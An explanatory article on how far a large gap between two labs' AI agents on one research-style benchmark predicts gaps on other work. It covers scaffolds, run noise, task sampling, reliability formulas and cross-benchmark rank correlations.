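# Does a large gap between two labs' AI agents on one research task predict gaps elsewhere?

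## What is in a gap between two agents' scores?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, reading files, running commands, and using the results to decide what to do next. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build competing agents, and researchers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for grading each attempt. Many recent benchmarks use tasks that imitate research, such as reproducing a published result, speeding up a training run, or choosing which experiments to run on a limited budget. Agents from two leading companies sometimes get very different scores on these tasks.

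Suppose lab A's agent beats lab B's by a wide margin on one such benchmark. How strongly this suggests that A's model will also beat B's on other work, and by how much, depends on what contributed to the two scores, and the model is only one factor.

### The parts of a test

The model is the trained network itself, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. On its own, it produces a reply and stops. It has no loop to keep it acting, so *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) does not count a bare model as an agent. The scaffold is the software that supplies the loop, along with the tools, the system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before anything else), the memory and the stopping rule. Many writers call this the "harness" instead. Some use "scaffold" only for what a developer assembles before the run and "harness" for the program that executes it,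 but working systems keep rebuilding the scaffold while the harness is running, so one word can serve for both.

An agent is a model together with a scaffold. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the two working together. Scaffolds that labs build for their own models, such as Claude Code for Claude and Codex for GPT, are called native scaffolds.

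Everything else that affects a score is the test setup: the wording of the task, the limits on time and tokens, the computing resources, the way the tester accesses the model, and the grading. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, sorts these choices into benchmark setup and model access. Epoch counts the scaffold as benchmark setup, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, but it is better to treat the scaffold separately when comparing labs, since labs build scaffolds too. The test setup also includes small rules on which testers may differ, such as whether to record a model's refusal as a failure or leave it out of the results.

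A research-style task is an open-ended task that resembles research work. The agent has to decide what to try, how long to keep at it, and which of its attempts to submit, rather than just find an answer as it would for an exam question.

### One run, from prompt to grade

Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made 48 such tasks in *FrontierCS 2*. For nearly all of them, they took the code that researchers had released with a paper, deleted the part containing the paper's contribution, and asked agents to write a replacement that beats the original. In one task, the missing part is a method for generating video faster by computing some of the model's internal comparisons exactly and estimating the rest.

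A run starts when the scaffold builds the first prompt from the system prompt, the list of tools and the task text, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a tool request or a final delivery. If it requests a tool, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation, checks whether the conversation is long enough to need condensing, and calls the model again. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes this cycle for its own scaffold, and OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the same kind of loop at the centre of Codex.

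On the video task, the agent has up to five hours and can submit code changes at any time. A separate judge program scores each submission on a set of development tests. Only the judge has access to the original code and the final tests. At the end, the agent chooses one submission for final grading. To pass, the new code must run in at most 0.96 times the original's time on every test clip and keep three measures of picture quality within narrow bands on each. None of the twelve agents passed. GPT-6 Astra's version was faster on every clip but missed the picture quality requirements on two, so it got the same zero pass rate as an agent that made no progress.

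*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) isolates a different part of research, choosing which experiments to run. The model under test describes an experiment in words, a second agent writes the code and runs it, and the first model reads the report and designs the next experiment. The second agent is the same for every model tested. The cycle repeats until the run has used 40 hours of computing on one H100 graphics processor or 120 hours of elapsed time. The grade is the chosen submission's score on test data that the model never saw. Both benchmarks test research, but a model could be excellent at choosing experiments and mediocre at rewriting someone else's video code.

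### A score as a sum

In an invented example, a research benchmark has 40 tasks. Lab A's agent solves 24 of them (60%), and Lab B's agent solves 14 (35%). Each agent runs in its own lab's scaffold and tries each task once.

Published comparisons often vary the scaffold and settings along with the model. On Mang and colleagues' 48 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code passed 58% of its runs, and every other agent passed fewer than half. Nearly all the models ran in their makers' scaffolds, and some ran at a higher reasoning-effort setting than others. Mang and colleagues name each agent by its model but say that the harness, or scaffold, "is part of what we measure".

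One can write the score of an agent on a task as a sum:

score = overall mean + model + scaffold + task + model-by-task + model-by-scaffold + run noise

| Term | What it is | Does it carry a gap over to other work? |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mean | The average over all agents and tasks | No, it is the same for both agents |
| Model | How far a model stands above or below average across tasks and scaffolds | Yes |
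| Scaffold | What a scaffold adds whichever model is inside it | Only where the scaffold comes along |
| Task | How easy the task is for everyone | No, it is the same for both agents |
| Model-by-task | A model's extra success or failure on this task, given its general level | Only to closely similar work |
| Model-by-scaffold | What a model gains or loses in this particular scaffold | Only with the same pairing |
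| Run noise | The luck of a single attempt | No |

The two "by" terms are interactions, which are effects that depend on the pairing. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) fitted sums of this kind to 30,859 agent runs on 22 benchmarks. Its version also has a scaffold-by-task term, because a scaffold can help performance on some tasks and hurt it on others. The method comes from educational testing, where a pupil's mark depends on the pupil, the questions and the examiner.

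Subtracting lab B's score from lab A's cancels the overall mean and the task terms, because both agents faced the same 40 tasks. The remaining 25 points are the sum of the differences between the models, the scaffolds and the interactions, plus luck. Only the difference between the models is a general advantage of A's model.

Each model appears only in its own scaffold, so the model, scaffold and model-by-scaffold terms always change together, and no statistical method can separate them using these 80 results. If both models had run in one shared scaffold, the scaffold term would have cancelled too, although that scaffold might still have suited one model better. Testers have seldom used a shared scaffold. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) assembled nine agent benchmarks in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* and found only two that anyone had run with the same scaffold on four or more of the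 models on their list.

Averaging over forty tasks reduces the effect of luck and of a model's oddities on single tasks, but not the effect of an oddity that all forty share. If the benchmark is full of code for graphics processors and lab A happened to train heavily on such code, all forty scores reflect the same local advantage. In their joint analysis of several benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues model this kind of shared oddity as a separate term, a model-by-benchmark interaction, and do not assume that it transfers to a new benchmark.

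### Three claims in one headline

"Lab A is far ahead at AI research" can mean that A's model will also lead on other work, that it will lead there by a similar amount, or that it would still lead on this benchmark if both models ran in a different scaffold. Each claim needs its own evidence. The second implies the first, but A could lead on other work by a much smaller amount. A lead that survives a new scaffold on this benchmark may still vanish on other work.

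**Leading elsewhere** is a matter of order, and the usual measure of order is rank correlation. It runs from -1, when two tests put the same models in opposite orders, to 1, when the orders match. Take five invented models with these scores:

| Model | Test X | Rank on X | Test Y | Rank on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 62% | 1 | 71% | 2 |
| Q | 51% | 2 | 74% | 1 |
| R | 44% | 3 | 65% | 3 |
| S | 30% | 4 | 40% | 5 |
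| T | 21% | 5 | 48% | 4 |

Spearman's version of the measure squares each model's difference in rank and adds up the squares, which gives 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 4. With n models the correlation is 1 - 6 × (that sum) / (n × (n² - 1)), here 1 - 24/120 = 0.8. Kendall's version, which Hardy and colleagues use, compares the order of each pair of models. Of the ten pairs that five models make, eight are in the same order on both tests and two are not, so the correlation is (8 - 2)/10 = 0.6. Both figures come from the same data, so a difference between a Spearman figure in one paper and a Kendall figure in another does not by itself show that the papers' results disagree.

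Both rank correlations look fairly high, yet the model that leads on test X does not lead on test Y. A rank correlation covers every pair of models, including those that are easy to tell apart, and the top two models are only one pair out of ten. It also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. If Model P had scored 95% on test X, neither correlation would change.

**The size of a lead** needs a different tool, because percentage points do not mean the same thing on every test. Item response theory, which also comes from educational testing, gives each agent an ability and each task a difficulty on one common scale. The simplest version is

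P(success) = sigmoid(ability - difficulty), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(-x))

An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. If its ability is one logit (a unit of log-odds) higher, its chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(-1)), or about 73%.

Assuming for simplicity that all 40 tasks are equally hard, lab A's 60% success rate puts its agent's ability 0.41 logits above the tasks' difficulty, and lab B's 35% puts its agent's 0.62 below, so the agents are about 1.02 logits apart. On an easier benchmark where A scores 95%, the same difference in ability would give B 87%, shrinking the gap from 25 points to 8. On a much harder one where A scores 10%, B would score about 4%, a gap of 6 points. Someone who saw only one of these smaller gaps might wrongly report that B had nearly caught up with A.

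The same curve makes scores near the top of a test poor evidence about ability. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a toy model in which a score of 50% on one hard mathematics test is enough to estimate an AI model's general capability to within about 0.75 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's single scale for it. With a score of 95%, the estimate is only good to within about 4 points.

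Single runs also vary widely around an agent's general ability. Mang and colleagues fitted an extended item response model to their results, with a term for how far each run was above or below the agent's general ability. The term's standard deviation was about 2 logits, enough to turn a 50% chance of meeting one of a task's standards into nearly 90% or just over 10%. Each agent tried each task once, so this spread includes both luck and how well the task suited the agent.

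Whether a gap survives a change of scaffold depends on the model-by-scaffold term, and researchers disagree about how much that term matters. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) left it out in *Agent Psychometrics*, treating an agent's ability as the sum of its model's ability and its scaffold's ability. They then predicted results for model-scaffold pairings that were not used in the fit. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software, their predictions gave a success a higher chance than a failure 93% of the time, compared with 95% for a fit that included the results being predicted.

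So plain addition works well across a broad range of agents, but this is weaker evidence about two leading labs. A baseline that used only how often other agents solved each task already reached 85%, so most of the accuracy came from knowing which tasks are hard. Ge and colleagues also warn that addition may stop working as labs train models alongside specialised scaffolds. This is most likely to happen with a native scaffold.

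Limited evidence already suggests that models and scaffolds interact. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), one change of scaffold widened the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from one task to three, out of 15, and GPT-4o's rank changed from scaffold to scaffold. Hardy and colleagues, who had far more data, could rank fixed pairs of model and scaffold much more reliably than they could rank the models themselves.

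In the invented example, nobody has yet tested model A in lab B's scaffold or model B in lab A's, and nobody has rerun either agent or tried it on a second benchmark. The 25-point gap could still come mostly from the models, or hardly from them at all.

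## How much can one task say about an agent?

Suppose the invented benchmark had one task instead of 40, and lab A's agent solved it but lab B's did not. A second attempt might reverse the result. A different task might also reverse it, even if each agent always got the same result on the original one.

Run noise is the variation between attempts when the same agent repeats the same task with the same settings. It arises partly because models generate text with some randomness. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) also lists retries, timeouts and outside services as causes. The result of a one-task test also depends on task sampling, which is the tester's choice of task, because every agent does better on some tasks and worse on others than its general level would suggest.

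### What rerunning a task can fix

If agents try one task n times each, their average scores miss their general levels by an error with this variance:

error variance = agent-by-task variance + run variance / n

Agent-by-task variance arises because agents do unusually well or badly on particular tasks, and repeating the same task does not reduce it. Suppose two agents each solve half of all tasks of some kind, but on one task A succeeds 90% of the time and B 20%. After a thousand runs of each agent on that task, the tester knows almost exactly that the gap there is 70 points, but is no closer to learning that the agents are equally good overall.

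*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) counts each task, rather than each run, as one data point. It averages three runs on each task, calculates the difference between two versions of an agent on each task, and divides the standard deviation of those differences by the square root of the number of tasks. This gives the standard error, which measures how far the average difference might be off. With only one task, there is no spread between tasks to measure, so rerunning it can't provide a standard error that applies to other tasks.

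Reruns still matter, because an agent's results can vary a lot between runs or hardly at all. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran the Astra model five times on each of 50 computer-use tasks, and the partial-credit score was identical every time on 48 of them. *AgentLens* (2026) deliberately used a mid-range model, GLM-5.1, whose results were much less stable. Of 32 test points, the agent passed 15 in all five runs, failed one in all five, and had mixed results on the other 16. Pass/fail results vary most when an agent is about equally likely to pass or fail. If p is the chance of success, the variance of one attempt is p(1 - p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.05 when p is 95%. Even so, the overall *AgentLens* score had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100, because the changes on individual tasks largely cancelled out.

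Detecting a small gap between agents takes many runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues ran six coding-agent configurations ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They calculated that detecting a two-point improvement takes about 9 runs and a one-point improvement about 36. The random error in an average score shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many runs.

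Large gaps on one task are much easier to distinguish from luck than small ones. Suppose agent A succeeds in all five of its runs and agent B fails in all five. If both agents had the same chance of success on each run, the probability of that result would be at most 1 in 1,024. A tester can therefore deal with run-to-run noise using fairly few runs, but those runs provide evidence about only one task.

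*DeltaScience* (2026) estimates the two sources of error separately. It gives each agent configuration five attempts at 65 scientific tasks and calculates the run-to-run variance from those repeats. To estimate the error from task sampling, it recalculates the gaps 5,000 times, each time using 65 tasks drawn at random from its own list, with repeats allowed. This procedure could separate 45 of the 55 pairs of configurations. It could not separate the other ten, even though each score was based on 325 attempts.

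### How closely tasks agree

How much one task reveals about others depends on whether the agents that solve it also solve the rest. Ndzomga (2026) measured this on eight benchmarks in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, a study of whether a subset of tasks can preserve an agent ranking. Ndzomga calculated the Spearman correlation between agents' results on each pair of tasks, then averaged the correlations. The average would be 1 if every task ranked the agents in the same order, and 0 if success on one task didn't help predict success on another.

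The last two columns of this table apply a formula explained below to Ndzomga's figures.

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Tasks | Average correlation between tasks | Reliability of all tasks together | Tasks needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web | Using live websites | 300 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 130 |
| TAU-bench Airline | Customer service | 50 | 0.08 | 0.81 | 46 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing published results | 45 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 36 |
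| SciCode | Scientific programming | 65 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 30 |
| GAIA | General assistance | 165 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 23 |
| USACO | Competitive programming | 307 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 20 |
| SWE-bench Verified (subset) | Software repairs | 50 | 0.29 | 0.95 | 10 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Work in a command line | 89 | 0.30 | 0.97 | 10 |

The correlations are low partly because the benchmarks use pass/fail grading, which limits how high a correlation can be when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half the agents solve an easier task, a tenth solve a harder one, and every agent that solves the harder task also solves the easier one. The correlation between the two tasks is then only 0.33, which is the highest possible with those pass rates.

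Random variation between runs lowers these correlations further, and most of these benchmarks recorded only one attempt per task. If half the variance in single attempts is luck, a true correlation of 0.20 shows up as 0.10. Averaging five attempts, as Terminal-Bench does, would raise the observed correlation in this example to 0.17. That may help explain why Terminal-Bench has the highest correlation in the table, but SWE-bench Verified's is almost as high without such averaging. Terminal-Bench also had by far the most varied field, with 101 agents in 23 scaffolds, and correlations tend to be higher when agents differ widely in ability.

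### From one task to many

Adding tasks helps because agents' general differences accumulate while their oddities on single tasks partly cancel. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of a test with k tasks whose average correlation is r:

reliability = kr / (1 + (k - 1)r)

The formula comes from adding up the scores on k tasks, each scaled to have a variance of 1. The part that the tasks share adds k²r to the variance of the total, while the parts specific to each task together add only k(1 - r). Dividing the shared part by the sum of both gives the formula.

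With the CORE-Bench Hard figure of r = 0.10, one task has a reliability of 0.10. All 45 tasks together have a reliability of 4.5 / 5.4, or 0.83, and 36 tasks are enough to reach 0.80. The formula also works for repeated attempts at one task, with r as the correlation between two runs and k as the number of runs, but the result then applies only to that task.

A reliability of 0.10 means that, if scores follow a bell curve and two agents are picked at random, the one that scores higher on a single task will be better on average over all such tasks about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With 45 tasks, the figure rises to about 87%.

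These odds assume that the tasks are drawn at random from one pool, so the 0.83 for CORE-Bench Hard applies to other tasks like those in CORE-Bench Hard, not to research in general. The odds also assume agents as varied as the ones Ndzomga studied. Two leading agents are usually closer in ability than a random pair, so a single task ranks them less reliably.

### Splitting the variance by source

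The Spearman-Brown formula combines all the variance that tasks do not share into a single error term. Generalizability theory separates that variance by source. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains that the theory is used to estimate how far a score from one set of conditions carries over to other conditions that the researcher would have accepted just as readily. A first study estimates how much variance comes from each source, such as tasks, occasions or graders, and from each interaction between sources. A second uses those estimates to predict the reliability of other designs, such as one with more tasks and fewer runs.

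The researcher has to decide whether the score is for comparing two agents or for testing whether one agent clears a fixed threshold. Task difficulty cancels out of the comparison, but it still matters for the threshold test.

Researchers developed the theory for tests of people, where practical tasks raise the same difficulty. Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, applied it to pupils and military personnel doing hands-on work. In one task, pupils investigated which of three paper towels soaks up the most water. In another, they used batteries, bulbs and wires to work out what was inside sealed boxes. Graders agreed closely with one another, but the same person could do well on one task and badly on the next. The interaction between person and task was the largest source of error in all five data sets:

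| People and work | Variance from person-by-task interaction | Reliability of one task | Tasks needed for about 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science investigations | 82% | 0.15 | 23 |
| School mathematics | 49% | 0.21 | 15 |
| California science assessment | 48% | 0.32 | 8 |
| Navy machinist's mates | 60% | 0.19 | 17 |
| Marine Corps riflemen | 55% | 0.12 | 35 |

A score from one task is about as reliable for pupils as it is for AI agents. Pupils' results still varied considerably when the tasks were more similar, even from one sealed box to the next.

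Shavelson and colleagues also tested 26 pupils on the same two science tasks in May and again in October. Only 4% of the variance came from lasting differences between pupils, while 32% came from how well a task suited a pupil. Another 59% came from the combination of pupil, task and occasion, which is the human counterpart of run noise. The sample was small and most of the pupils scored high, so the 4% is probably too low for pupils in general. Still, the result raised doubts about studies that had tested each person only once. A 1999 follow-up, *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, concluded that part of the apparent task effect was variation between occasions. A benchmark that runs each agent once per task has the same weakness, since its results can't separate agents that are bad at a task from agents that had a bad run.

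### The same method applied to AI

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) applied generalizability theory to more than 4,000 language models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download. They split the variance in scores on six benchmarks by benchmark, model architecture, contributor (a grouping of submissions by source and documentation) and deployment type (such as chat or untuned).

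The benchmark accounted for 43% of the variance, because some benchmarks are harder. Contributor accounted for about 9%, architecture for 4% and deployment type for 2%. Another 15% was residual, and the remaining 27% or so came from interactions. The 9% for contributors probably reflects differences in training data, computing power and tuning methods that the leaderboard does not record.

For comparisons between models, only the other 57% matters. When the published shares are added up, a little under half of this 57% comes from differences between kinds of model that hold across benchmarks. About a quarter comes from kinds of model doing better on some benchmarks than on others, and the last quarter is the residual. Some of the residual may reflect lasting differences between individual models of the same kind, so probably at least half of the variation between models' scores on one benchmark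 reflects differences that hold across benchmarks. A single task is a much less reliable guide, because a benchmark score averages hundreds of questions. These figures also come from models answering questions, without the long chains of actions in which agents can go wrong.

For agents, the closest equivalent is *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, in which Hardy and colleagues fitted the sum of terms described earlier. In their main analysis, the variance between models was about 0.61 on the log-odds scale, less than the model-by-task variance of 0.77. The model-by-benchmark variance was 0.27, and interactions involving both the model and the scaffold added 0.43. The remaining 3.29 combined run noise with effects specific to one combination of model, scaffold and task, which could not be separated with the data.

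By these estimates, one run of one task has a reliability of 0.61 / 5.37, or about 0.11, as a measure of a model's general level. If all of the 3.29 were run noise, unlimited reruns would remove it and raise the reliability to 0.29, the most that repeating one task could achieve. Unlimited tasks from the same benchmark, in the same scaffold, would raise it to about 0.46. Using tasks from several benchmarks helps more. For a fixed number of tasks, Hardy and colleagues projected a reliability of 0.44 if all came from one benchmark and 0.75 if they were spread over nine.

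The estimates have wide margins, and they do not independently confirm Ndzomga's, because seven of Ndzomga's eight benchmarks come from the same leaderboard. Reliability also depends on the scale used. Hardy and colleagues put the reliability of CORE-Bench Hard at 0.97 for ranking agents, while the Spearman-Brown calculation gives 0.83. The higher figure is for an underlying ability to succeed, estimated with pass/fail grading taken into account, while the lower is for the percentage of tasks solved, which leaderboards normally report.

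### When the one task is long and has a continuous score

Research-style tasks often take hours and produce a numerical score, such as a program's speed or a trained model's accuracy. A numerical score contains more information than a pass/fail grade. For example, it would have distinguished GPT-6 Astra's near miss on the FrontierCS 2 video task from an attempt that made no progress.

One run may not be enough to measure how well an agent does a task. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents scientific tasks that required them to find a published specialist model, set it up and use it within 5 to 20 minutes. They ran each of 432 configurations five times on each of four tasks, varying the model, the time limit and the information in the prompt, among other things. In 42% of cases, the same configuration finished in some runs and not in others.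 Among runs that made a genuine attempt at the three tasks with comparable scores, 54% of the variance in scores was between repeated runs of the same configuration. The reliability of a single run was therefore 0.46. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging five runs raises it to 0.81, which is consistent with the paper's recommendation of about five runs for comparing configurations.

Continuous scores have their own problems. One task was to estimate the redshift of galaxies, which is related to their distance, from images. Its score is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for always guessing the average, but it has no lower limit, so a few terrible runs can drag down the mean. The specialist model scored 0.75 when used properly, while the agents' completed runs averaged -0.11. Runs that never finish have no score, and they made up 38% of all runs on a task about how RNA molecules fold. Comparing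 only the finished runs could make an agent that gives up on the hardest attempts look better than it is.

A precise score on one task also doesn't carry over to the next. Wiedmann and colleagues tested three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model. On RNA folding, the average scores of the best and worst sizes differed by 1.25 times the typical standard deviation between runs. On the redshift task, the gap between the best and worst sizes was only 0.17 standard deviations. A tester who used only the RNA task would have reported a large difference between the models that almost disappears on the redshift task.

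In tests of people, a single result can be unreliable even when the task is long. In *Generalizability of New Standards Project 1993 Pilot Study Tasks in Mathematics*, Linn, Burton and colleagues (1995) found that a pupil might need to do between 9 and 17 school tasks, each taking one to three hours, for a dependable result. A long task gives an agent more chances to recover from a mistake, but one early decision can also affect everything that follows.

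The correlation between agents' scores on different long research tasks is less certain than for the shorter tasks in Ndzomga's table. But if scores are equally spread out on each task, the best estimate of the gap on similar tasks is the observed gap multiplied by the reliability. A 40-point lead on one task would then predict an average lead of 12 points on the others if the reliability is 0.30, as on Terminal-Bench, and 4 points if it is 0.10.

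## Do models that lead on one benchmark lead on others?

A benchmark with enough tasks can rank agents reliably on its own kind of work, but that ranking holds on other work only to the extent that different benchmarks agree. Epoch AI calculated the Spearman rank correlation between each pair of 15 benchmarks in its public database and found a median of 0.73. Epoch also sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs within a category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, so models that do well in mathematics tend to do well in coding too. Epoch cites this agreement as the reason for fitting its Capabilities Index.

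Epoch AI's write-up is inconsistent in two places. The caption gives the number of benchmarks as 17, but the method description gives 15, and one passage swaps the within-category and cross-category figures. A later summary in Epoch AI's newsletter gives 15 benchmarks and figures of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 across them.

Epoch warns that its correlations rest on few models, since two benchmarks needed only five models in common to be included. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), a study of how models handle conversations in European languages, shows how little can be learned from five models. It compared its own ranking of five models with four other benchmarks. Kendall's correlation was 0.60 with LMArena, where people vote on chatbot answers, and 0.00 with BrowseComp, a test of web research. This means that LMArena put eight of the ten pairs of models in the same order as the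 study did, while BrowseComp matched on five, the average expected by chance.

If two tests are unrelated, the standard error of a Spearman correlation over n models is 1 / sqrt(n - 1), which is 0.5 for five models and 0.27 for 15. High correlations can also be unreliable. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict the effects of changes at companies. Its ranking of 12 models had a correlation of 0.92 with their ranking on real changes, but the 95% interval ran from 0.50 to 0.92. Leaving out two changes at American banks lowered the correlation to 0.73. Epoch's median over about a hundred pairs of benchmarks is steadier than any single correlation, although many of the pairs include the same models.

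The second warning is that models released years apart are easy to rank. METR Time Horizons, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would put those two in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, and Epoch expects benchmarks to disagree more about their order. A comparison between two leading labs' current models is more like the Fiction.liveBench case.

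### Why similar models are harder to rank

Researchers usually validate a new benchmark by checking that it ranks models as older ones do. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues examined this practice in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (2024), before agents became common. A later version, *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*, covered more than 40 benchmarks and concluded that overlooked choices of method, including which models to compare, can significantly change the result. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) restates the advice to use at least ten models with a range of performance levels.

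That advice is useful to a developer who wants to know whether a new benchmark measures roughly the same thing as older ones. It is less useful for comparing two leading labs, because benchmarks agree more across models of widely varying ability than among the strongest models alone. In *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026), two overall rankings of 603 model configurations had a Spearman correlation of 0.97, yet Muse Spark 1.3, at its second-highest effort setting, was eighth in one and thirteenth in the other.

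Statisticians call this effect range restriction. To see how it works, put both tests on scales where the standard deviation across all models is 1. If the scores follow a straight line with some scatter, a model's score on the second test is r times its score on the first, plus scatter with a variance of 1 - r². Now keep only models with similar scores on the first test, so that the standard deviation of those scores is u instead of 1. The variance that the first test can predict shrinks from r² to r²u², while the scatter stays the same. The correlation is the square root of the predictable share of the variance:

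r' = ru / sqrt(1 - r² + r²u²)

With Epoch's r = 0.73, the correlation falls to 0.47 in a group half as spread out as the whole field (u = 0.5), and to about 0.31 when u = 0.3. These drops come entirely from the narrower spread, since the tests and models are unchanged. The formula is for Pearson correlations but also works approximately for rank correlations.

*AgentVQA* (Gupta, Konan and colleagues, October 2026) offers a check. It tested models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about images and videos from situations that agents face, such as choosing the next tap on a phone screen. It reports scores in five domains for 22 configurations, from GPT-4o to Gemini 3.7 Flash. Two GPT-5.6 models appear twice, once with extended reasoning and once without.

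Based on those scores, the table below shows the Spearman correlations between the Games domain and each of the others, for all 22 configurations and for the ten with the best Games scores.

| Games compared with | All 22 | Best ten at Games |
|---|---|---|
| Web Agents | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| Egocentric Videos | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Spatial Planning | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Robotics | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.34 |

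The spread of Games scores among the best ten is 0.35 times the spread among all 22. Starting from a correlation of 0.78, the formula predicts 0.40 for the ten, close to the actual average of 0.34. The individual correlations for ten configurations are very uncertain, so much of the difference between 0.07 and 0.66 may be due to chance.

Noise lowers correlations between benchmarks, just as it does between single tasks. The correlation between two sets of scores equals the correlation between the underlying abilities multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. If both tests have a reliability of 0.80, perfectly correlated abilities produce scores that correlate at only 0.80. An observed correlation of 0.73 would then imply that the abilities correlate at 0.91. Part of the disagreement between benchmarks is therefore measurement error that longer tests would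 reduce.

### Turning a correlation into odds

A correlation is easier to use as the chance that the leader on one test also leads on the other. If the scores on both tests follow normal curves, then for a randomly chosen pair of models that chance is

P = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

The chance that two tests put a pair of models in the same order is 50% when r = 0 and 100% when r = 1. Epoch's correlation of 0.73 gives 76%, and the 0.31 for similar models gives 60%. These odds are illustrative, since real scores seldom follow a normal curve closely and u = 0.3 is assumed. Kendall's correlation needs no such assumption. Without ties, half of (1 + Kendall's correlation) is exactly the share of pairs that the two tests put in the same order.

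A large lead should be more likely to carry over to a second test than the lead in a random pair, because many random pairs are close together. Suppose the leader is d standard deviations ahead on the first test, and r is the correlation between the two tests. Its expected lead on the second is r × d, and the actual lead varies around that with a standard deviation of sqrt(2(1 - r²)). In the whole field, a model that leads by two standard deviations on the first test has an expected lead of 1.46 on the second, with a standard deviation of 0.97, so it leads again about 93% of the time. Among the similar models, the expected lead is 0.61 with a standard deviation of 1.35, so the model leads again about 67% of the time.

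The two leads in that comparison differ in absolute size because two standard deviations of the narrow group equal only 0.6 standard deviations of the whole field. A lead of 0.6 standard deviations in the whole field gives the same 67% odds. Under these assumptions, the odds depend on the size of the gap on a common scale, whoever the competitors are. The odds would still be 93% for two leading models that were two whole-field standard deviations apart.

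But the 93% figure applies only if the tester knows nothing about the models beyond their scores on the first test. A tester comparing leading labs usually knows that both models are strong on many other tests, which makes it more likely that a huge gap on one test comes from something specific to that test.

If each score is the sum of a model's general strength and a part specific to the test, a correlation of 0.73 between two tests means that general strength accounts for 73% of the variance. If general strength varies only 0.3 times as much among leading models as in the whole field, and the test-specific parts vary just as much, the correlation among the leaders is about 0.20. A model that leads by two whole-field standard deviations on one test then also leads on the other about 69% of the time, instead of 93%. How well such a gap predicts a lead on another test therefore depends mostly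 on how similar the two models are already known to be.

### From general tests to agent tests

Many of Epoch's benchmarks test a model's answers without any scaffold, whereas research-style tasks need an agent that can work for hours. Three studies compared model rankings on question-and-answer tests with rankings on agent tests or on questions drawn from agent tasks, and their results look contradictory.

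Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *APTBench*, found the least agreement. They compared developers' published scores for twelve models, most of them with downloadable weights, on general tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics and on four agent tests (SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and two customer service tests). Most of the correlations between general and agent tests were negative. Six models scored between 86% and 88% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but their scores on SWE-bench Verified were up to 30 points apart. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GLM-4.5 scored below 80% while DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2 scored above 92%, but the three did about equally well on SWE-bench Verified.

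Gupta and colleagues found moderate agreement between model rankings on their agent questions and rankings on MMMU-Pro (university-level questions with images), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and ChartQAPro (reading charts). The correlation was much higher between the Spatial Planning part of their test and SpatialWorld, where models act in simulated surroundings and see the results of their actions, even though their own test is multiple-choice.

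In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) tried to predict agent scores from questions that cost little to run. They used 14 models that had already been run on four agent benchmarks in the same scaffold, OpenHands. For each agent benchmark, their method picked 100 questions from more than 44,000 in 19 non-agent benchmarks. It favoured questions on which the models' results correlated with their agent scores, and questions that captured the main differences between models. A regression then predicted each model's agent score from its answers.

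To test the method, Song and colleagues left out one model at a time, chose the questions and fitted the regression using the other 13, and predicted the missing model's score. The predictions were off by 3.8 percentage points on average. A separate version that predicted only which of two models would do better was right for 84% of pairs.

| Study | Models compared | What the general test was | What the agent test was | Correlation |
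|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | 12, mostly open, up to Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.1 | Knowledge, coding and mathematics | Software repairs, command-line work, customer service | Mostly negative |
| Gupta and colleagues | Some of 22, from GPT-4o to Gemini 3.7 Flash | MMMU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, ChartQAPro | Multiple-choice questions from agent situations | 0.67, 0.59, 0.44 |
| Gupta and colleagues | 12 | Spatial Planning questions | SpatialWorld | 0.90 |
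| Song and colleagues | 14, from Kimi K2 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 | 100 questions picked for each agent test | General assistance and three kinds of software work | 0.67 to 0.89 |

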